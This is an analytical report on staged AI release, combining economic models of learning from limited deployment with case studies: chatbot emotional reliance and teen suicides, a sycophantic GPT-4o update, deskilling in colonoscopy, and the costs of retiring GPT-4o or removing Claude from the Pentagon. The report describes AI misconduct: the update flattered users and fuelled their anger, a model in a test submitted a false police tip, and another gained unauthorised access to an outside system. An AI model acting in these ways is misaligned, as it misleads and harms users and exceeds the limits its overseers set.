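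In their model, the chance of learning something from a test is (users / κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to make learning certain and α is less than 1. If κ is a million and α is a half, a test with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of teaching something, and a test with 250,000 has a 50 per cent chance. The first testers each add the most to this chance, so when a system looks too risky to release, a small test is better than none.

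If the chance of discovering harm in Gans's example is the square root of x instead of x, the best level of irreversible adoption falls from 0.46 to about 0.30, and the value of the plan doubles to 0.18. Adoption falls because society can learn more while exposing fewer people.

Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why taxes work badly when developers are more optimistic than the public. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million from a product and thinks it will do $10 million of harm, while the regulator expects $80 million of harm. If the law makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $10 million and releases the product. Liability is weaker still if the developer cannot pay for all the damage.

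The regulator could charge developers in advance for the expected harm. But the right charge would depend on each developer's private beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Optimistic developers also expect more good news from a test, so a uniform tax leads different developers to run tests of different sizes. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the number of users directly, which doesn't require knowing what the developer believes. If the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the regulator sets a maximum number of test users, looks at the results, and then approves the product or withdraws it.

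The gap between developers and society widens when users underestimate the harm to themselves. Normally people would pay less for a chatbot that weakened their memory, which would give its developer a reason to fix the problem. If they don't notice the effect, they pay the full price and the developer loses nothing.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of beta testing. The example fits only partly, because Anthropic mainly wanted to give defenders time. OpenAI's internal trial of its model for long tasks is a closer match, because it revealed faults the company had not expected.

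Businesses that buy AI may also prefer to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Fast progress makes full deployment less attractive, because the firm may build its systems around a product that soon becomes obsolete. A pilot lets the firm learn how to use AI without committing to full deployment. Firms' own costs therefore give them some reason to keep their decisions reversible, but a pilot that goes well for the firm may still harm other people.

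Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case in which the model's later period does not count, so the regulator allows products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and bans the rest. That seems too crude. In Gans's model, partial adoption can be worthwhile even if the first users cannot reverse their choice, because everybody else can still learn from them.

The other limit is that testing at the end of development does not fully control what companies decide to build at the start. This result comes from an earlier version of the paper, which Guerreiro and colleagues revised in 2024. In that version, developers also choose how far to depart from existing technology, and some may build riskier systems than society would like. The regulator could threaten to reject every system that is too ambitious, but developers know that once they have built one that turns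 out to be useful, the regulator will want to approve it.

### What the models leave out

In Gans's model, the first AI system is as powerful as the second, which leaves out the main argument for releasing AI while it is weak. Suppose the worked example is changed so that the first version brings a benefit of 0.5 and can do damage of only 0.5, while the second keeps its original benefit of 1 and possible damage of 3. The best level of irreversible adoption then rises from 0.46 to about 0.76, as supporters of early release would expect.

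But suppose the second version can do damage of 6, and people who cannot give up the first version end up with the second. They should then not adopt the first version at all, even though it is worth using on its own. If people can give up the first version, they should adopt it fully in both cases. So an early system's weakness is a good reason to release it only if using it does not commit people to a much more dangerous successor.

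Even this assumes that harm from the stronger version would show up in the weaker one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that safety knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable. If half of it survives each unit of progress, an eighth is left after three units. Learning early is best if the knowledge keeps its value and later models do not make safety research more productive. Otherwise it can be better to delay some of the learning until there is a model closer to the one that matters, though society is less protected in the meantime.

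Another omission is a disaster that kills everyone, from which a planner cannot learn by doing. The damage d is a loss that society survives and can weigh against benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman note that the economist Charles Jones's conclusions about AI and human extinction depend heavily on how averse people are to risk, whereas their own planner is risk-neutral. Gans says his model mainly concerns more familiar harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs.

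*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two risks of catastrophe. One comes from having a model in use and builds up every month. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Slowing down gives researchers more time to make the next step safer, but it also prolongs exposure to the current model. With invented numbers, if the current model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month, a year's delay adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from the next step by more than that.

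The signals in these models are also better than real ones. In Gans's main model, there are no false alarms, everybody believes the evidence, and full adoption is certain to reveal any harm. If the effects are slow or hard to trace, people might notice harm with a probability of only 0.4x. In the worked example, this lowers the best level of adoption from 0.46 to zero if adoption is irreversible. If it is reversible, full adoption is still best, but its value falls from 0.535 to about 0.16. Disputes about the evidence, such as those over early warnings about leaded petrol, have a similar effect because a planner who waits for an undisputed signal may never receive one.

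Finally, Gans's model has a single planner who wants what is best for society and has the power to do it. Real governments have to find out what companies know, a problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo include in their model. There are also many governments, and Gans notes that countries can learn from one another's experience, which gives each of them a reason to let others go first, so the world may learn too little.

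In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (June 2024), Gans drew a more cautious policy lesson than his table might suggest. He recommended small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and changes to institutions and infrastructure that make adoption easier to reverse. The worked example supports both ideas, since reversibility raises the value of adoption about sixfold. But if Callander is right that a growing industry gains the power to block new rules, wide adoption may leave a government unable to act on what it learns, even where the technology itself would be easy to remove.

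## How fast the effects of AI products have come to light

Four dates help to measure how long people take to learn about and respond to an effect of an AI product: when a company released the product, when somebody first saw a sign of the effect, when the public recognised it, and when a government or court first imposed a binding response. The number of users at each date also matters, because those people live with the effect until somebody acts.

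In the quickest case, a fault became public in about three days. In other cases, finding any evidence has taken years, and researchers still disagree about what it means.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

People were growing attached to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, came out in 2017. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, followed in 2022. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile adults. The next month, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app, Chai.

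These warnings came within four months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but they concerned small companion apps. ChatGPT looked like a different kind of product, a tool for writing and answering questions. It had a million users within five days and 100 million weekly users a year later. Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, had only about 20 million monthly users by late 2024. As ChatGPT became better at conversation, more people confided in it.

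In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him away from his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

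OpenAI discovered another fault much faster. On 25 April, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, it updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples online almost immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and all free users had the old version back by the next day.

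OpenAI's checks before the launch had missed the problem. The new version did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI needed the wide release to see what was wrong, which supports its argument for learning from real use.

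The public learned about ChatGPT's flattery in three days but didn't learn about Adam Raine's death for more than four months. Anyone could see the flattery by asking ChatGPT about a bad business idea. A dangerous conversation that develops over months is private, and the person having it may not want anyone to know. OpenAI describes recognising this kind of risk as a difficult, long-term challenge because the signs can be subtle and scattered across many messages.

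Suicide statistics would probably not have revealed the danger either. About 720,000 people kill themselves each year worldwide. If 800 million chatbot users were typical of the world's population, roughly 70,000 of them would do so each year even if chatbots had no effect, and a few hundred extra deaths would be very hard to detect. Adam Raine's parents suspected ChatGPT because they found his conversations with it on his phone. This written record made it possible to connect ChatGPT to his death, but it cannot show whether he would have lived if he had not used ChatGPT.

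### What companies and governments did about it

On the day the Raine family sued it, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company admitted that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month, and the company introduced them at the end of September.

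In October OpenAI estimated that in a typical week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that means about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third, though some people may belong to more than one.

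These figures show how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide each year, and many of them presumably now talk to a chatbot. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to know how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the number of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 on new tests. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976 out of 1, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the model would have done better in ordinary use.

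In August, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It may well have been, but the August version did badly when OpenAI tested it more thoroughly two months later. OpenAI fixed much of the problem quickly once it could measure it, but did not develop the measurements until nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. The protest over GPT-4o's retirement that August had also shown how attached some users were to the model.

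Companies also added protections for minors. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026 so it could apply stricter settings to those it judged to be minors. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

The first American laws came soon after the lawsuits. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California's law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user every three hours to take a break and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can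 sue. The law's definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

State attorneys general have since sued under older consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then reinforcing their delusions, giving them dangerous medical advice and helping them plan violence. OpenAI replies that it has protections for young people that many other AI products lack. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models, which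 has little to do with the harms they describe.

This response was slow by software standards but fast compared with the one to social media. Instagram was 13 years old when 42 attorneys general took legal action against its owner, Meta, in 2023. Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The earlier cases probably helped, because lawyers already had a legal theory and some reason to expect results. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

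### Loss of skill among doctors

Skills fade without any dramatic event to alert people. The best-known evidence that AI can cause skills to fade is the Polish study of colonoscopy, a procedure in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for precancerous growths called adenomas. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is easy to measure by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

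Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

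The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

The study has serious limits. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed from the earlier patients. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for every difference. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancerous, hardly changed.

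The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The decline in performance may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also did not count the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to miss.

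If the Polish result is real, the effect appeared in the clinics' records within about three months, but it took years for outsiders to hear of it. The study period ended in March 2022, and the researchers finished collecting the data that October. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review from February 2025, mentions an early version of the result, and the full study came out in August 2025. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and its results were published a year later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, still found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

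### When nobody is left to compare

The Polish data also show that a comparison can easily mislead once people have started using AI. Before the clinics had any AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after the clinics introduced it, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without. A researcher who saw only the later figures would have concluded that AI helped, though the doctors may have been doing no better with it than they used to do on their own. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier randomised trials, because doctors in those trials also did some examinations with AI and some without.

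Comparing users with non-users gets harder as a product spreads. Suppose that using a chatbot for homework lowers pupils' exam scores by 10 points, and a researcher asks one class to use it and another not to. If everyone complies, the difference between the classes is 10 points. If 80 per cent of the second class use a chatbot anyway, their class average falls by 8 points and the difference shrinks to 2. The researcher would then need about 25 times as many pupils to detect it, because the sample required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The few pupils who don't use AI are also likely to be unusual, as were the programmers in METR's experiment who were still willing to work without it.

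Short experiments on learning are still possible. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues ran one in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand pupils. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils who practised without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in an exam where AI was not allowed. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The researchers released these results in July 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch.

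The experiment lasted only a few sessions, so it can't show what happens to a child who uses chatbots throughout school. No child has done that yet, and by the time some have, it may be hard to find classmates who haven't used chatbots to compare them with. Researchers could compare those children with earlier generations, but the pandemic and smartphones affected pupils' learning in the same period. Some schools acted without waiting for evidence. New York City banned ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later.

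The evidence on hiring is even less clear. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University reported on payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way, and pay had changed little. We would expect this pattern if companies were using AI in place of new recruits while keeping their existing staff.

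But interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, had overhired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson's group tried to allow for such causes by comparing workers within the same firm, though this can't rule out every other explanation. Most executives in Yotzov's survey saw no effect on employment. Individuals can't supply much evidence either, because a graduate who doesn't get a job rarely knows whether a company would have created one if AI didn't exist.

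Measuring before a product arrives would help with all of these problems. The Polish researchers could see a decline only because the clinics had records from the months before they introduced AI. A school system could test pupils' unaided writing before it buys a chatbot, and delay the purchase in randomly chosen schools. These steps are easy to take before the release but often impossible afterwards.

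### The false police tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, during one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company did not notice for more than two months, even though developers control the model in such tests and record everything it does.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude claimed to have seen somebody matching a description near the scene of an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The website marked the message as spam, and no detective received it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's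 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October and the public on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including getting around restrictions on data, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

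Another incident took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test that had accidentally been connected to the internet. When Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents, it overlooked the set containing this one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the overlooked transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

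In both cases Anthropic had the evidence from the start, but nobody had looked at the right part of it. OpenAI was similarly slow to notice the unauthorised channels its agents opened in May 2026. These delays may be shorter than usual because both companies employ people to look for such behaviour, whereas a small business that uses an AI agent to fill in forms may keep few records and never read them.

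### Which effects appear quickly

The table gives the dates for each case. User numbers are for ChatGPT unless otherwise noted. Some dates are a matter of judgement. For example, the table uses August 2025 for reliance on general chatbots because the Raine lawsuit made it a national issue in the United States that month, although specialists had been worried for years.

| Effect | Release | First sign | Public recognition | First binding response |
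|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in a GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 (500 million users) | Within days | By 28 April 2025 (500 million) | None before OpenAI withdrew it |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | November 2022 (1 million in five days) | Early 2023, on companion apps (about 100 million a month) | August 2025 (700 million a week) | Italy, February 2023, for Replika only; New York, November 2025 (over 800 million a week) |
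| Loss of skill in colonoscopy | Late 2021 (19 doctors in the study) | By February 2025, in data from 2021–22 | August 2025 | None known |
| Weaker learning in schools | November 2022 | July 2024, from an experiment in 2023 | Still in dispute | New York City schools, January to May 2023 |
| Fewer junior jobs | November 2022 | August 2025 (700 million a week) | Still in dispute | None known |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 (one model in an internal test) | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | None known |

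Early release quickly reveals faults that users can see in a single conversation and have a reason to complain about. Rare but serious harms take longer to discover. They are more likely to occur when a product has many users, but somebody still has to find a record that connects them to the product. Reliance on ChatGPT took nearly three years to become a national issue, while the number of users grew several hundredfold. Users may also enjoy the behaviour that harms them, as the ratings for the flattering GPT-4o suggest, and then they have little reason to report it.

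Wide release is a poor way to learn about effects that build up slowly. Gans's assumption that wider use makes discovery more likely fits flattery well, but for skills, learning and jobs, wider use can also remove the people researchers need for comparison. Researchers would probably learn more from a limited release if they took measurements beforehand and some people still worked without AI. The Polish clinics met both conditions, but only because they had joined a trial testing whether AI helps doctors detect cancer.

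## How hard AI products have become to change

Changing an AI product after people learn that it does harm has a control cost, which can include money, time, lost service and political effort. Since August 2025, companies, governments and voters have tried to retire a popular chatbot model, remove another from military networks, stop data centres and rewrite AI laws. These attempts give some idea of how high the control cost has become.

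A change can be slow or fail for reasons other than entrenchment. A government may postpone a rule because it has learned something new, or because of a quarrel that has little to do with dependence on AI. The cases are also a biased sample, since they include only changes that somebody tried to make. People may never attempt a change that looks hopeless, so the most entrenched uses of AI could be missing.

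### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the clearest case of users resisting a change. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, paying customers objected, and the company relented within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

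OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because people with free accounts could not choose it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people.

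Because of the delay, OpenAI ran an old model for six more months. The company says the complaints also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. So OpenAI could withdraw the model, but it had to carry over part of what people were attached to. If warmth leads some people to rely too heavily on a chatbot, retiring the model removed only some of that risk.

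Some ChatGPT users tried to keep GPT-4o by making their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-4o to software developers through its API, which lets other programs use the model.

Entrenchment caused most of the six-month delay, since OpenAI had wanted to remove the model in August and its users stopped it. But the case may be unusual. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, only four months after its release, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People have less time to grow attached to a model that lasts four months than to one that is the default for over a year, so fast replacement may make models easier to withdraw.

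### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense quickly came to depend on Anthropic's Claude. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the department's security requirements for classified networks. It won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its two prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before.

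President Trump then told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September.

Officials knew this would be difficult. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes one who said before the break that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in military operations in Iran.

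Many Claude users did not want to lose it. Air Force Times (2026) found that some staff and contractors considered it better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. Pentagon users warned that replacing it could take 18 months (Capacity, 2026).

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work on Maven, a military intelligence system, had moved months earlier. On that schedule the change would take about seven months, which is a few weeks past the department's own deadline but less than half the time that users had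 feared.

Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to describe the move as a success, and the last 10 per cent may have been the hardest. Even so, the gap between 18 months and seven is a reason for caution when people who rely on a product estimate how hard it would be to replace, because they want to keep it, even though they know the most about the work involved.

### What the replacement cost

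Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that engineers can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but the Pentagon then has to put the new model through security reviews and rebuild each connection to other software. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, says that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

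Staff also have to unlearn habits they formed with the old model. After months with Claude, they knew which requests it handled badly and which answers to check. Kahn worries that at first they will look for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. No budget would include this difficulty, which is greatest for the people who had learned to use Claude best.

If, to use invented figures, 50,000 people each lost two working days to relearning, at $500 a day, the cost would be $50 million, a quarter of the original contract's maximum value. The cost would probably have been higher if the department had used Claude as an agent, because organisations that let AI agents carry out their work will have more to rebuild. Kahn describes the system the department used as more like a chatbot that sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon or do anything else directly.

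Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute, a lesson Collingridge would have recognised. The department now wants several models, which makes it less dependent on any one company but no less dependent on AI. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once.

### A change that was not a correction

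The Pentagon case shows what replacing an AI supplier involves, but the department wanted to remove limits on how it could use AI, not to correct a harm it had discovered. Fortune (2026) quoted its position that a vendor must not restrict the lawful use of a critical capability. A government that is able to drop a dangerous product can also drop a supplier because it dislikes the supplier's safeguards.

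The argument about safeguards continued after the replacement. OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours, then added protections against surveillance after a public backlash. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's (The Washington Times, 2026).

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Hegseth's department had issued its designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two places. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a judge in California called one designation unlawful retaliation and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

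Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. If Anthropic eventually wins, the department will already have replaced Claude.

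### How easily companies switch

Private companies reacted to the Pentagon's decision within days. An investor in defence start-ups said that ten of its portfolio companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These firms depended on military contracts, so keeping Claude could have cost them far more than replacing it. Their quick response shows that companies can switch AI products under heavy pressure.

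Under ordinary conditions, few companies seem to switch AI suppliers. In July 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published a survey of 150 technical leaders. Over the previous year, 11 per cent had switched to another supplier, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50 per cent to 25 per cent in about a year and a half. Market shares can shift that quickly without much switching if the market is growing and new customers, or existing customers with new projects, choose a different supplier.

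So a low rate of switching isn't good evidence that companies are stuck. They may be satisfied, or find that the next model from the same supplier is good enough. Demirer and colleagues' finding that most firms concentrate on one model isn't good evidence either, for the same reasons. The best test of whether companies are stuck is what happens when a supplier disappears.

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the company switched them off to comply with the US order, only a few days after Fable 5 became public. More than 30 people from industry and universities soon signed a letter asking the administration to release the model. They cited international competition and the need to repair weaknesses in computer networks, according to *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (Kelley, 2026).

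Habits or contracts probably don't explain the letter, because they had only those few days to form. Its signatories wanted the model because it was useful for defence, which makes any kind of control harder. Whenever attackers may soon have similar tools, switching off the best model weakens defence from the first day, even if nobody has come to depend on it. The order was based on new information about the model's safeguards.

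### Money and jobs

Callander's theory predicts that the industry's political power will grow with its size. Its investments are already enormous. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast spending roughly $500 billion between them that year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest public offering ever, and the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

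A share offering gives pension funds and small investors a stake in a company's growth. If a new law reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, its shareholders, many of whom vote, would lose about $175 billion. But investors do not always resist restraint. Eleven days after the offering, Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run, and on 4 December the shares stood about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune. Many things move a share price, so the rise shows only that the announcement did not cause a collapse.

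The wider economy depends less on the data centre construction boom than one might expect from the amount spent. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centres had so far raised US economic output by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the figure to about 0.6 per cent. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, or about one American job in 500. If a government slowed the building of data centres, it would do some economic damage, but far less than taking cars off the road would have done in 1970.

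### What the campaign money bought

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, $21.3 million of it on a single congressional contest. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote a law on the safety of frontier models, ran in that contest and lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, quotes him as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

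The sum includes money for Bores as well as against him, and he might have lost anyway. Still, other legislators will have noticed that writing an AI bill can bring millions of dollars into a primary. Bores's defeat in the congressional primary did not undo his bill, which New York's governor had already signed in December 2025.

In the general election, an even smaller share of the money went to competitive races, only 5 per cent of what AI groups spent directly. Leading the Future, a network whose backers include an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still reported $34 million in cash. The adverts often avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advert praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought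 back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. Public First, the rival network with money from Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Public First had an obvious interest in saying so, and voters may have had reasons unrelated to AI.

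### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, they voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

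These votes are the best evidence against the idea that AI is too entrenched to control. Local voters said no even though the companies involved are among the richest in the world and millions of Americans were using AI daily. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group that promotes American competitiveness in AI, 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Olson would have put little weight on a survey, but people in these towns also voted.

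The votes also came when Collingridge would expect control to be easiest. Most people who would gain from a proposed data centre live elsewhere, and few residents depend on it before it is built. Once it is running, the local council may rely on the taxes it pays.

A town can reject a data center without gaining any influence over what companies do with AI. The developer can take the project to another of the more than 3,000 counties in the United States. If enough places refuse, data centers will take longer and cost more to build, which would affect the whole industry. But a voter who wants lower electricity bills can't use the same ballot to call for chatbots that are safer for children.

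### Europe postpones its rules

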